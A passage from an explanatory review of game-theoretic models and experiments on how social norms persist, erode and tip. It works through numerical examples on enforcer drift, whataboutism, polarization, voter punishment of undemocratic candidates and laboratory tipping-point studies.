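In the basic running example, zero compliance and full compliance are both stable by the same test. The response curve has zero slope at each, so small disturbances vanish at once. Only the tipping point at 70 per cent, where the curve jumps, is unstable.

The whataboutism curve rises steeply from zero and then flattens, so it can cross the diagonal only once above zero. Because an S-shaped curve starts out nearly flat, it can have a stable equilibrium at each end. La Ferrara and colleagues point out that their condition is local. When it holds, a population near an equilibrium will return to it, but there may be other equilibria.

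Eliaz and Spiegler's curve is steep at zero because some people barely enjoy the offence, so even a tiny risk of condemnation deters them. Suppose instead that people's pleasure from the offence is spread evenly between 0.005 and 1.1 times what an effective rebuke would take away. If only a handful of people condemn, the expected penalty is then too small to deter anyone, so collapse is stable. In a second stable equilibrium, 10.9 per cent uphold the norm, and the tipping point between the two is about 4.2 per cent.

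The published model therefore has only one stable equilibrium partly because it includes enough people whose pleasure is close to zero. Eliaz and Spiegler expect their results to carry over to other distributions of pleasure. That seems right for the erosion of the norm, but the claim that only one equilibrium is stable carries over only if the distribution also includes enough of these people.

### How condemners can disappear unnoticed

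A norm can also weaken while everyone still obeys it. When nobody violates the norm, people who would condemn a violation and people who would let it pass behave identically and do equally well. Biologists call a behavior evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone has adopted it, any small group that behaves differently does worse. Readiness to condemn is therefore not evolutionarily stable in a fully compliant population, and the number of people who would never condemn anyone can rise or fall by chance, a process called drift.

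Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, study what this means for villages that share a fishery, forest or pasture. Their model has three types of people: defectors, who take too much; cooperators, who restrain themselves but never punish; and enforcers, who restrain themselves and punish defectors. People gradually imitate whichever type is doing better.

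Suppose 100 people share a fishery and each defector gains an extra 1.6 by overfishing. Each enforcer takes 0.08 from each defector and loses 0.01 in doing so. Defectors do worse than cooperators when there are more than 20 enforcers, since 20 × 0.08 = 1.6. A group made up only of defectors is also stable, because the first few enforcers would have many people to punish and would deter none of them.

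Suppose that the village has 40 enforcers and 60 cooperators, and that 5 per cent of people take up overfishing. The overfishers lose more than they gain, so the outbreak dies out. But punishing them leaves the enforcers worse off than the cooperators, so slightly more people copy the cooperators, and enforcers fall to about 39 per cent of the village. The catch between outbreaks stays the same as the enforcers decline, but after about a dozen outbreaks of this size, too few enforcers remain to stop the next one.

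New arrivals can counteract this. In Sethi and Somanathan's numerical examples, newcomers continually replace between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the population. If they are equally likely to be of any type, the village can settle at about 56 per cent cooperators and 44 per cent enforcers, with defectors below 1 per cent. If the newcomers are all defectors, restraint does not last. A slight tendency to copy the majority, as in Henrich and Boyd's model, would also sustain enforcement if most people are enforcers to begin with.

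Drift is not a problem in the whataboutism model, because the fanatics in each camp always leave something to condemn.

Sethi and Somanathan apply their theory to the forests of Kumaun in northern India. Before the British conquest of 1815, nearly all the forest belonged in practice to particular villages, whose customs limited its use. Between 1911 and 1917 the colonial government took over large areas, and villagers responded with mass protests and fires. In 1925 it lifted nearly all restrictions on the oak forests, but opened them to every resident of Kumaun instead of returning them to the villages. People could now legally cut wood in other villages' forests, and deforestation over the next five years was faster than ever before. The episode fits the model's prediction that a norm fails quickly once sanctions no longer reach the people breaking it. But we can't tell from it how many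 enforcers the villages had beforehand, which we would need to know to test the theory of drift.

### When careless judgement spreads

Condemning the right people also takes attention, and group members can become careless about it. *Threshold behavior of a social norm in response to error proneness* (Le and Baek, 2025) models a population in which people can help one another. Each act of help burdens the giver half as much as it benefits the recipient. Under a rule called Simple Standing, anyone who refuses to help a person of good reputation gets a bad reputation, and any other act earns a good one. People help only those they think well of, but they sometimes misjudge.

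If the population misjudges less than about 15 per cent of the time, a newcomer who judges more carelessly than everyone else does worse, because others notice the unjustified refusals to help. Above that threshold the newcomer does better, because careless people avoid the burden of helping and others misjudge too often to reliably hold it against them. People then imitate the newcomer, making the population still more careless until judgements are no better than a coin toss, even though nobody has rejected the norm or replaced it.

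Under a stricter rule, Shunning, careless newcomers always do worse, but the rule sustains almost no cooperation. Only someone who helps a person with a good reputation gets a good reputation. One mistaken bad reputation therefore leads to others, because anyone who gets the chance to help that person gets a bad reputation too, whether they help or refuse. By Le and Baek's formulas, when people misjudge 5 per cent of the time, their average opinion of one another is 0.81 out of 1 under Simple Standing and only 0.05 under Shunning.

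### Rare errors and the very long run

Only a large enough disturbance can move a population from one stable outcome to another. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) model people who usually move towards whatever does well given how others behave, but who never stop making occasional mistakes. Once in a while, enough of them err at the same time to push the population past a tipping point. If errors are rare, the population spends nearly all its time in the outcome that takes the most simultaneous errors to leave, which Young calls stochastically stable.

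In the basic running example, where temptation is 1 and guilt is 0.3, suppose there are ten people and s = 1. Compliance is then the better choice only if at least seven of the ten comply. Four people breaking the norm by mistake are enough to end full compliance, but seven must comply by mistake to restore it after total violation, so collapse is the stochastically stable outcome even though full compliance is dynamically stable.

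| Strength of sanctions, s | Errors needed to end the norm | Errors needed to restore it | Favoured in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 | Collapse |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | Collapse |
| 1.2 | 5 | 6 | Collapse |
| 1.6 | 6 | 5 | Norm |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | Norm |

The favoured equilibrium changes when the tipping point is one half, which happens at s = 1.4. Above that value, someone who expects half the others to comply does better by complying. Game theorists call an equilibrium with this property risk-dominant. The norm in this example can be an equilibrium with s as low as 0.7, but it needs sanctions twice as strong to be favoured in the long run.

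Whether people are better off under the norm doesn't affect the count. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same temptation, everyone gets 3 when all cooperate and 1 when all defect, yet at s = 1 the long run favours universal defection.

### Will the long run ever arrive?

Suppose the ten people reconsider once a month and each makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. With s = 1, the four or more simultaneous errors needed to end the norm occur about once in 42,000 years, and the seven or more needed to restore it occur about once in 70 billion years. Collapse is therefore the more durable outcome, as the theory predicts, but errors are very unlikely to end the norm within a committee's lifetime. With 100 people, ending the norm takes 31 simultaneous errors, which would happen about once in 3 × 10³⁶ months.

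Sethi and Somanathan set random jumps aside. Citing the economist Glenn Ellison, they argue that such jumps are extremely rare when each person's payoff depends on what the whole population does. So on the time scale of a village, the outcome depends on where the village started and what has happened to it since.

The long run can matter in small groups that make frequent mistakes. If the same ten people reconsider every day and err 5 per cent of the time, the norm lasts less than three years on average and would take about 33,000 years to return by chance.

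It can also come quickly when people respond only to their nearest neighbours. Imagine 100 people living around a lake, each with two such neighbours. With s = 2, a person complies if at least one of the two does. If two adjacent people comply by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and their outer neighbours have a reason to join. The norm can then spread around the whole lake. When each person errs 1 per cent of the time, two neighbours err together about once in every 100 rounds, however long the lawlessness has lasted. If everyone instead responded to the whole population, restoring the norm would take 35 simultaneous errors.

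With s = 1, a person on the lake complies only if both neighbours do, so two adjacent violators are enough to bring the norm down. A national norm about what politicians may say on television is probably closer to the case where everyone watches everyone, while a norm about keeping a shared stairwell clean is closer to the lake case.

The prediction also depends on assuming that errors are equally likely whether or not the norm is in force. People in a lawless society might experiment more than people in an orderly one, because they have less to lose. Suppose that the ten people with s = 1 err 1 per cent of the time when the norm is in force but 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. Seven simultaneous errors in the lawless state are then more likely than four in the orderly one, and the norm is in force about 82 per cent of the time. Without evidence about who departs from the usual behaviour,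 and when, counting errors can support either outcome.

### Which norm comes next?

Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, work out which norm a population will move to from its current one, rather than where it will end up in the very long run. Their model includes milder and harsher versions of a custom, since few customs are all-or-nothing. People weigh the burden of each version against the disapproval they face for doing less than others. If disapproval matters more than the burden, the existing norm stays in place; otherwise, the result depends on how people treat small departures from the norm.

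Suppose following the full custom lowers a person's payoff by 2, following a milder version lowers it by 1, and ignoring the custom doesn't lower it. If any departure from the full custom draws disapproval that lowers the payoff by the same amount k, nobody chooses the milder version, because ignoring the custom draws the same disapproval and avoids the loss of 1. People follow the full custom while k is above 2 and abandon it entirely once k drops below 2.

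Now suppose that disapproval grows with the square of the departure, so that the milder version brings a loss of k and ignoring the custom brings a loss of 4k. When k falls just below 1, the milder version brings a total loss of slightly less than 2, while ignoring the custom brings a loss of nearly 4. People switch to the milder version. Once most have done so, ignoring the custom is only a small departure from what others do and becomes the better choice, so the custom disappears in two steps instead of one.

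Jindani and Young use the two cases to explain why duelling died out suddenly in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century but lingered in France. French duellists went back to swords and often stopped at first blood. By the second half of the century, about 2 per cent of French duels ended in a death, down from an estimated third or more at its start. The explanation is plausible, but Jindani and Young infer the shape of the disapproval from how each custom ended rather than measuring it separately.

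Sometimes there is no stable outcome to predict. Jindani and Young give an example with three people who may each spend from 0 to 6 on display. Besides what they spend, each loses 2 for every rival who outspends them and gains two-thirds for every rival they outspend. When nobody spends anything, one person gains by spending 1, and the others then do better by matching or beating it. Spending rises until someone spending 4 has one rival at 4 and another at 5. Staying at 4 is worth −6, moving to 5 is worth about −4.3, and dropping to 0 is worth −4, so this person drops to 0. A second person follows, the third cuts back to 1, and spending starts to rise again.

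## Does polarization weaken norms?

Many people blame polarization for the loss of civility, but the word can refer to several different changes. Two camps may come to feel more strongly about the same remarks. An audience may split over what deserves punishment, or private tastes may spread apart until a norm is easy for some people to keep and very hard for others. Each of these changes can weaken a norm or, under some conditions, strengthen it.

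### Stronger feelings in both camps

Eliaz and Spiegler add polarization to their model of whataboutism by multiplying both g, the most pleasure anyone in the speaker's camp gets from an offensive remark, and b, the most offence anyone in the rival camp takes, by the same factor, k. If k is 1.1, members of party A enjoy a joke about an opponent's husband 10 per cent more than before, and members of party B mind it 10 per cent more.

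At g = 1.1 and b = 1.2, the average pleasure in one camp is 0.55 and the average hurt in the other is 0.6, so their feelings about the same remark are 1.15 apart. Raising k to 1.1 widens the gap to 1.265. In this sense k also measures how far apart the camps are. With λ, outsiders' readiness to condemn, at 0.45 as before, the results are:

| k | Share upholding the norm, benchmark without whataboutism | Share upholding the norm, with whataboutism | Occasions ending in a successful rebuttal |
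|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 15.3% | 44% |
| 1.05 | 43% | 11.1% | 55% |
| 1.1 | 42% | 7.3% | 68% |
| 1.15 | 41% | 3.7% | 83% |
| 1.21 | 39% | 0% | 100% |

The norm vanishes once k reaches 2/(2g − λb), or about 1.2. Without whataboutism, the same increase in feeling would lower the share only from 45 to 39 per cent.

The benchmark falls so little because outsiders' anger rises in proportion to speakers' enjoyment. When speakers enjoy the remark 10 per cent more, outsiders condemn it 10 per cent more often, so they deter as many people as before. Insiders deter fewer people because a rebuke still takes away 1 while the speaker's pleasure has grown. Whataboutism magnifies this small loss, as it did when g alone rose.

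If only the hurt (b) rose by 10 per cent, the share upholding the norm would rise from 15.3 to 19.5 per cent. If only the enjoyment (g) rose by 10 per cent, the share would instead fall to 4.6 per cent. When both rise together, the extra enjoyment has the larger effect, so the share falls.

Polarization removes the norm from the least sensitive occasions first. In the earlier example, the norm has already disappeared from the ordinary debate. It would disappear in the week the husband falls ill if feelings became about 10 per cent stronger, and in the week of his funeral if they became about 36 per cent stronger.

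All of this assumes that a rebuke takes away exactly 1, however heated politics becomes. If people also care more about what their own party thinks of them, a rebuke may take away more. If the penalty rose by 10 per cent along with the feelings, the share upholding the norm would rise to 19.5 per cent, the same as if only the hurt had grown. A rise in the penalty of about 7 per cent would keep the share where it was.

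Polarization may also weaken norms by making people care less about what the rival camp thinks. At k = 1.1, the norm survives only if an outsider's undeflected rebuke hurts at least 89 per cent as much as an insider's, up from 78 per cent at k = 1. Speaking to the other camp may also take more effort, which lowers λ. If that effort also rose by 10 per cent, outsiders would condemn no more often than before, and the share would fall to 4.6 per cent instead of 7.3. Eliaz and Spiegler hold the penalty and λ fixed and don't test the model on data, so the effect of polarization in real politics depends on quantities that nobody in this debate has measured together.

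Norm-breaking may also cause polarization. In a draft paper, Wright et al. argue that when the opposition accuses a leader of harming democracy, the leader's supporters reply with whataboutism and come to dislike the opposition more. This would create a feedback loop in the model. If k rises by 0.01 for each 10 per cent of occasions that end in a successful rebuttal, then at g = 1.1 it settles at about 1.06, and the share upholding the norm settles at 10.6 per cent. If k rises twice as fast, the share ends up below 1 per cent.

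### An audience that disagrees about what to punish

In the whataboutism model, stronger feelings don't change which acts people condemn. Members of party A may enjoy the joke about the husband, but nobody attacks a politician for declining to make it. In a more divided society, some of them might call that politician weak or disloyal.

In the running example, let x be the share of people who condemn violations and y the share who condemn compliance just as harshly. A person then complies if

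t ≤ h + s·(x − y).

If the two groups are equally large, their sanctions cancel out, and a temptation of 1 exceeds guilt of 0.3. Sustaining the norm takes 70 per cent support if everyone else stays quiet, but 85 per cent if they all condemn compliance.

Dimant, Gelfand and colleagues (2026), in *Divided We Act*, study this kind of polarization with a model and an experiment on about 2,400 Americans. In the model, a person called the Decider divides 100 between two recipients, A and B, who have opposed political views. The Decider has an ideal division, and loses half the square of any departure from it plus whatever punishment an observer imposes. The best choice is

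amount given to A = ideal amount − slope of expected punishment,

where the slope is the extra punishment the Decider expects for giving A one more. Someone whose ideal is 80 and who faces a slope of 20 gives A only 60. Punishing every division by an additional 1,000 would change nothing, because the Decider can't avoid that punishment by behaving differently. What deters people is the difference in punishment between one choice and another.

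Whether a divided audience weakens this deterrent depends on how each observer punishes. Suppose everyone in a united audience wants an equal split, while half of a divided audience wants A to get everything and the other half wants B to get everything. Each observer can punish by up to 10. The table shows the average punishment a Decider can expect.

| How an observer punishes | United audience, equal split | United audience, everything to one person | Divided audience, equal split | Divided audience, everything to one person |
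|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if the division is more than 60 away from the observer's ideal, otherwise nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| In proportion to the square of the distance | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| In proportion to the distance | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 for any departure from the observer's ideal | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

If observers tolerate moderate disagreement, as in the top row, polarization makes the equal split more attractive because it is the only choice that outrages nobody. With squared punishment, polarization makes no difference, since a one-sided division brings an extra 2.5 in punishment whether or not observers are polarized. With proportional punishment, polarization removes the deterrent because the Decider expects a punishment of 5 whatever they do. If observers punish every departure equally, polarization pushes the Decider towards an extreme.

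Dimant and colleagues ran the experiment in two waves, one shortly before the 2024 presidential election and one after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Each of the 1,804 Deciders first divided 10 dollars in private between a Trump supporter and a Trump opponent. Each then divided another 10 dollars between two new people, knowing that an observer would see the decision and could reduce the Decider's 100-point bonus. The observer paid 3 points for every 10 taken away.

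Before the second decision, each Decider saw a chart of what the possible observers considered the most appropriate division. The average was an equal split in every chart, but nearly all observers favoured an equal split in the "tight" version, their opinions varied more in the "loose" version, and most favoured one recipient or the other in the "polarized" version. The researchers assembled these groups from participants in an earlier session and told Deciders that they did not represent the general population.

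Average inequality was 0.41 in private, on a scale where 0 means an equal split, 0.5 means a 75–25 split and 1 means giving everything to one person. With an observer, it was 0.22 in the tight version, 0.26 in the loose one and 0.33 in the polarized one. The polarized audience therefore reduced inequality less than half as much as the tight one. Deciders' own political sympathies also influenced their choices more when the audience was polarized.

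The observers' behaviour explains why. On average, they punished in proportion to the distance between the Decider's choice and their own opinion, as in the third row of the table. When the researchers weighted the observers' answers to match the polarized chart, a Decider faced almost the same punishment for every possible division. Deciders expected punishment to depend less on their choice when opinion was polarized, but they underestimated how much less. If they had known how little their choice mattered, they might have ignored the observer completely.

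A further experiment tested whether the charts changed behaviour only by telling people what others thought was right. Deciders who saw a chart but chose in private behaved just like those who saw no chart, so the effect seems to come from expected punishment. The strength of this effect is less certain. Expected steepness is how much more punishment a person expects for an extreme division than for an equal one, on a scale of 0 to 10. Based only on the differences in steepness that the charts caused, one extra point reduced inequality by about 0.11. A plain comparison between participants gave only 0.01, perhaps because people's stated expectations were an imprecise measure of what they believed.

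The polarized group was artificial, and participants as a whole were less divided than they thought. Both Trump supporters and opponents most often said an equal split was the most appropriate, but Deciders mostly expected each side to favour its own. People may therefore behave as if their audience is polarized when it is actually fairly united. Dimant and colleagues suggest making the hidden agreement more visible, which would help only where agreement exists.

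The election changed behaviour less than one might expect. After it, deciders chose somewhat less unequal divisions in private, and observers punished more, mainly because Trump supporters did. The charts had the same effects in both waves. The four researchers cite several papers, including their own earlier *Strategic Behavior with Tight, Loose, and Polarized Norms* (2025), as evidence that people respond to the spread of opinion or behaviour around them as well as to the average.

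Observers did not know the Deciders' politics, so the experiment does not show whether a polarized audience treats insiders and outsiders differently. Each observer also punished independently, and nobody could rebuke an observer for punishing too much or too little. In a real dispute over the joke about the husband, each camp might also punish its own moderates, which would make restraint even less attractive.

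### Private tastes that move apart

People can also become polarized in how much they want to break a norm. In the basic example, everyone faces a temptation of 1, and either everybody complies or nobody does. Suppose instead that half the population has a temptation of 0.2 and the other half 1.8, so that the average is still 1. Guilt alone makes the first half comply, because it is 0.3 and their temptation is only 0.2. The other half violate the norm, because they lose at most 1.3 by doing so, which is less than 1.8. Compliance settles at 50 per cent wherever it starts.

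Smaller differences between the two halves have less drastic effects:

| Temptation of each half | Stable levels of compliance |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.1 | 0% or 100% |
| 0.75 and 1.25 | 0%, 50% or 100% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 0% or 50% |
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 50% |

As the two halves of the population move apart, full compliance becomes impossible once their temptations differ by more than 0.6, but total violation remains possible until they differ by 1.4. Beyond that, some people always comply. Polarization this large would raise compliance from zero to half in a society that ignored the norm, and lower it from full to half in one that fully respected it.

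Gavrilets (2020), in *The dynamics of injunctive social norms*, finds the same pattern in a model where people differ in how much they value the norm for its own sake. When the population consists of two groups with moderately different values, a new stable outcome appears in which about half the people comply. When the groups are further apart, this outcome becomes possible under a much wider range of conditions, and outcomes with very high or very low compliance become rarer. In populations without two distinct groups, more variation in values tends to raise compliance where the average person cares little about the norm and can lower it where the average person cares a lot.

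In another version of Gavrilets's model, people can also actively punish violators, but doing so leaves them worse off. With two groups, the model can have up to four stable outcomes, which can differ in how many people punish as well as in how many comply. When punishers lose a lot, mainly people with strong personal convictions punish. Two polarized societies with the same mix of opinions could therefore have quite different levels of condemnation, depending on where they started.

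Norms like these give people only two choices, to comply or not, but often there are many options in between. Michaeli and Spiro (2015), in *From Peer Pressure to Biased Norms*, give the example of Muslim schoolgirls choosing between a burqa, a hijab, a scarf and no head covering. Each girl has her own preference but also feels pressure from every classmate who dresses differently. A norm exists if many of the girls make the same choice even though their preferences differ.

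Such a norm is possible only if classmates put substantial pressure on even small differences, and if they matter enough that people will give something up to avoid that pressure. If classmates barely notice small differences and mind only large ones, each girl can move slightly away from the common choice towards her own preference. Since everyone's preference is different, no two girls end up dressing exactly alike.

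Who upholds the norm then depends on whether pressure or inner discomfort rises more abruptly with small departures. If pressure does, people close to the norm conform, and those far from it do as they like. Michaeli and Spiro call this an alienating society. If discomfort does, a small insincerity feels almost as bad as a large one. People close to the norm then follow their own taste, since a slight difference attracts little pressure. People far from it face much more pressure, and once they compromise at all, they may as well conform completely. Michaeli and Spiro call this an inverting society, because the people who dislike the norm most uphold it.

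A wider spread of tastes has opposite effects in the two societies. Suppose that in an alienating society, people's ideals are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the norm is 0. A person's discomfort equals the distance between their ideal and what they do, and conforming spares them pressure worth 1.2 times the share who conform. If everyone conforms, even the person at 1 does better by conforming, because the discomfort of 1 is less than the pressure of 1.2. If ideals instead range from −1.3 to 1.3, people whose ideals are more than 1.2 from the norm stop conforming, which leaves 92 per cent. That reduces the pressure, so the share falls to 85 per cent, then 79, and eventually to zero.

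Suppose that in an inverting society any insincerity causes a discomfort of 1, and the pressure on a person is 2.5 times the average difference between their behaviour and other people's. If ideals range from −1 to 1, about 45 per cent of people conform to the norm. Widening the range to between −1.3 and 1.3 raises this to about 62 per cent, because more people are far enough from the norm to give in.

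Michaeli and Spiro focus on the related question of whether a norm can survive far from the average taste. In the alienating example, with ideals between −1 and 1, suppose tastes gradually drift away from an old norm. Everyone still conforms when the norm is 0.2 from the average taste. At a distance of 0.5, 62.5 per cent conform, and at 0.8 only 25 per cent do. By the time the distance reaches 1, the norm has gone. In an inverting society, by contrast, a norm becomes easier to sustain as it moves away from the average taste. A custom can therefore outlive the group that founded it and the tastes that made it popular.

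Their examples of norms that may not match private tastes include heavy drinking among students and codes of honour. But the theory does not establish which kind of society these examples come from, and the prediction about polarization reverses from one kind to the other.

### Do voters punish their own party?

Norms of democracy are a test of whether people will punish their own side when politics is polarized. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, describe democracy as self-enforcing when politicians expect enough of their own supporters to vote against them for behaving undemocratically. Voters differ over policy in their model but all prefer candidates who respect democratic principles. If one of two candidates violates such a principle, some voters will choose the other candidate whichever of the two is the violator. They are the voters whose ideal policy lies in a band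 midway between the candidates, and the width of that band is

δ / (α × distance between the candidates' policies),

where δ is the weight that voters put on democracy and α is the weight they put on policy.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 1, voters are spread evenly along that scale, and δ/α is 0.1. If the candidates stand at 0.3 and 0.7, the band runs from 0.375 to 0.625 and contains a quarter of the voters. If they stand at 0.1 and 0.9, it contains an eighth. The band also becomes half as wide if voters care twice as much about policy. If more voters hold extreme views, fewer voters are in the band, whatever its width.

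Graham and Svolik tested the model on 1,691 American voters in August and September 2018. Each voter made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, whose party, policies and personal characteristics varied at random. In some choices one candidate had taken an undemocratic position, such as saying the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party appointed. An undemocratic position reduced a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually see, the loss was only 3.5 percentage points.

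When the candidates came from different parties and neither had taken an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of voters chose their own party's candidate. The share fell to 54.8 per cent when their party's candidate had taken such a position, so only about 13 per cent of the voters who would otherwise have supported that candidate defected. Graham and Svolik estimate that voters penalize a violation by their own party about half as heavily as one by the other party, and they found this double standard among both Democrats and Republicans.

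Voters punished candidates more for underpaying their taxes or having extramarital affairs than for taking undemocratic positions. Among the undemocratic positions, prosecuting journalists lost a candidate 16.1 points, ignoring court rulings 14.1, and banning protests 10.2.

Primary elections may not be a better safeguard against undemocratic candidates than general elections, although they let voters reject such a candidate without voting for the other party. An undemocratic candidate lost 13.3 points in contests between two candidates of the same party, slightly more than the 10.4 in contests between parties. But supporters of the rival party punished the violator most, and most states don't let them vote in that primary.

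The results also support the predictions about polarization. When the candidates had the same policies, or differences that cancelled out, 15.9 per cent of voters deserted the undemocratic one. Far fewer did when the candidates were as far apart as possible. Because the researchers assigned policies at random, this is good evidence that distance between candidates weakens punishment. They also estimated that an undemocratic candidate would lose 12.9 points in an electorate made up only of centrists and 3 points in one made up only of extremists. The second estimate is imprecise (confidence interval −4.1 to 11.1), and centrists may differ from extremists in more than their views on policy.

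A real election gave similar results. On the eve of Montana's special election for the House of Representatives in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter who was questioning him about health care. Most voters had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with those cast on election day, using the 2016 results to allow for differences between the two groups. In the 87 precincts with suitable records, the assault lowered Gianforte's share on election day by about 3.6 points. Voters in moderate precincts punished him, but those in strongly Republican precincts did not, and he won by 50.2 to 44.1 per cent. Graham and Svolik acknowledge that some voters may have been reacting to his temper rather than to an attack on the free press.

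Disagreement over what counts as undemocratic doesn't explain much of what Graham and Svolik found. They had asked the same voters about the practices one to three weeks earlier, and the vast majority had called them undemocratic. Their estimates barely changed when they took each voter's own rating into account. But Dolan (2025), in *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy*, reports a study which found that people have different ideas of what democracy is and that some overlook attacks on minority rights as a result, so the audience can be split over what to punish.

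Later studies mostly agree that party loyalty makes voters more tolerant of violations of democratic norms. *Why do we vote for undemocratic politicians*, a review of research on Western democracies, concludes that most voters put party loyalty above democratic principles. In two experiments with 2,352 participants, Paul Teas found in *Partisan or Principled* (2025) that both Democrats and Republicans tend to tolerate violations that help their own side, though not always to the same degree. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization* adds that voters overlook violations more readily when a candidate offers the identity policies they want.

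These voters may still disapprove. *Citizens as a democratic safeguard* (Jacob 2024) separates disliking a politician's conduct from being willing to withdraw support at the next election. In its survey experiment in Poland, citizens firmly disliked attacks on core electoral institutions. But a politician who expects complaints and no lost votes has little reason to stop. In the running example, a person can disapprove strongly while adding almost nothing to s, because the only sanction that would matter to the politician requires electing someone whose policies that person opposes.

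## How have norms collapsed in experiments and in history, and can they return?

Voters who dislike a violation but still vote for the violator weaken a norm without necessarily ending it. Researchers can't easily learn from real politics what finally ends a norm, because they can't rerun an election with one thing changed. They have therefore brought small groups into laboratories, let a norm form in each, and tried to overturn it.

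### Tipping a norm in the laboratory

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. Partners earned money if their names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was, but each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then brought in accomplices who always used a different name.

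In five groups the accomplices made up less than 25 per cent, and the old name survived. On average, 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the accomplices made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the other members adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single extra accomplice was enough to change the outcome.

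A quarter of the group could change the name everyone used because players knew only what their own partners had done. Someone who knew the true shares would have stayed with the name that three-quarters used. The researchers found that most choices fit a simple rule: use whichever name would have done better against roughly the last 12 partners. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, about 3 per cent of the other players will, by chance, have met it often enough to try it. That makes the new name slightly more common, so about 5 per cent of them try it next, then 7, and the share keeps growing until everyone has switched. By the same calculation, the share stops growing at about 2 per cent if the accomplices make up only 21 per cent of the group. In the researchers' own simulations of large populations, the tipping point was 24.3 per cent.

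The researchers don't expect the 25 per cent threshold to hold everywhere. Earlier estimates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent, and in their model people with longer memories are harder to sway, although the critical share stays well below half even when people remember more than 100 rounds. The experiment also left out most of what makes norms hard to change. Nobody cared which name won, and the loss from using the wrong one was automatic, so nobody needed to enforce the convention.

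Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied a norm that people come to dislike. Their 1,020 participants formed 54 societies, most with 20 members. In every round, each participant met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. Over the rounds, green became the more profitable colour for more and more participants, and eventually for all of them. But partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was larger when more people in the society were choosing the other colour. The first people to abandon blue therefore lost the most.

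Let b be what a person gains by choosing the preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty, and γ the number of rounds by which the person expects their own switch to speed up the change. The person abandons blue once the share of others who have done so reaches

0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ) × b/p.

Someone who expects to influence no one has a γ of zero and switches once the share of people who have left the norm reaches 0.5 − 0.5b/p. Andreoni and colleagues call this share the tipping threshold, because past it even such people gain by switching. A threshold of 30 per cent corresponds to a tipping point of 70 per cent compliance, as in the basic running example.

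A person goes first only if the formula gives zero or less. The table shows how many people would go first if γ follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, one of the cases the researchers simulated.

| Tipping threshold | Gain as a share of the penalty (b/p) | Rounds a person must expect to save before going first | Share of people who expect that much |
|---|---|---|---|
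| 23% | 0.54 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 35% | 0.30 | 2.3 | 9% |
| 43% | 0.14 | 6.1 | Practically nobody |

At a threshold of 30 per cent, the 31 per cent who switch first are enough to get most of the others to switch, and then everyone. At 43 per cent, there is nobody to follow. The model therefore predicts that change is certain when the threshold is below about 35 per cent and quickly becomes very unlikely above it, even though everyone would be better off under green in either case.

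The prediction was right in 96 per cent of the societies. The people who left the norm first tended to be more willing to take risks and more averse to conformity. In one version, participants chose how heavily to penalize a mismatch. They set the penalty too high, and the blue norm persisted after it had become harmful. This version comes closest to condemnation, since participants decided how much others would lose by standing out, and they did not lower the penalty when doing so would have helped them all.

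Everyone in these societies knew how and when tastes would change, so misjudging one another could not have kept the norm going. David Smerdon, Theo Offerman and Uri Gneezy tested in a laboratory experiment whether misjudgement also matters. A bad norm was much more likely to persist when participants were unsure what the others preferred. It also lasted better when a person's payoff depended more on what others did. So a high enough penalty can sustain a norm even when everyone knows it is bad, and uncertainty about what others prefer can sustain a bad norm that would otherwise collapse.

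People may keep a norm that most of them dislike even when they can talk to one another. Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, added a delay between supporting a change and the change taking effect, which made groups more likely to keep such a norm. Communication helped people choose better norms, but not reliably when they were very uncertain whether a change would come.

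### What an election result can do

Public news can surprise people who have misjudged one another's views. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white Americans supported racial segregation. News that everybody hears can have more effect than the same news told privately to one person, because it also changes how people expect others to react.

Suppose that in the basic running example 80 per cent of people condemn violations, and a quarter of them do so only because they think nearly everyone agrees. A violator loses 0.3 in guilt and 0.8 in sanctions, which together exceed the temptation of 1. If one person learns privately that agreement is much weaker than it looks, the others still condemn violations, so that person still complies. If a newspaper prints the true level of agreement, the insincere quarter stop condemning violations and only 60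 per cent of people still do. A violator then loses only 0.9, so the norm fails even though nobody has changed their mind about the violation itself.

Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, looked for this effect in Donald Trump's rise. In 2018 they recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told half of them about Hillary Clinton's 2016 win in the central county and the other half about Trump's win in the wider metropolitan area. They then offered each participant a cash bonus for letting the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Half the participants knew their answers would stay anonymous. The researchers gave the others reason to think that people from the area might see their names beside their decisions.

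In a second experiment, 1,830 Democrats each divided two dollars between themselves and someone who had agreed to the donation. They knew whether that person had decided in private or in public, and whether Trump or Clinton had won in the person's area.

| | Clinton won, private | Clinton won, public | Trump won, private | Trump won, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed to the donation | 30% | 20% | 31% | 33% |
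| Average amount Democrats gave a donor | $0.78 | $0.81 | $0.78 | $0.88 |
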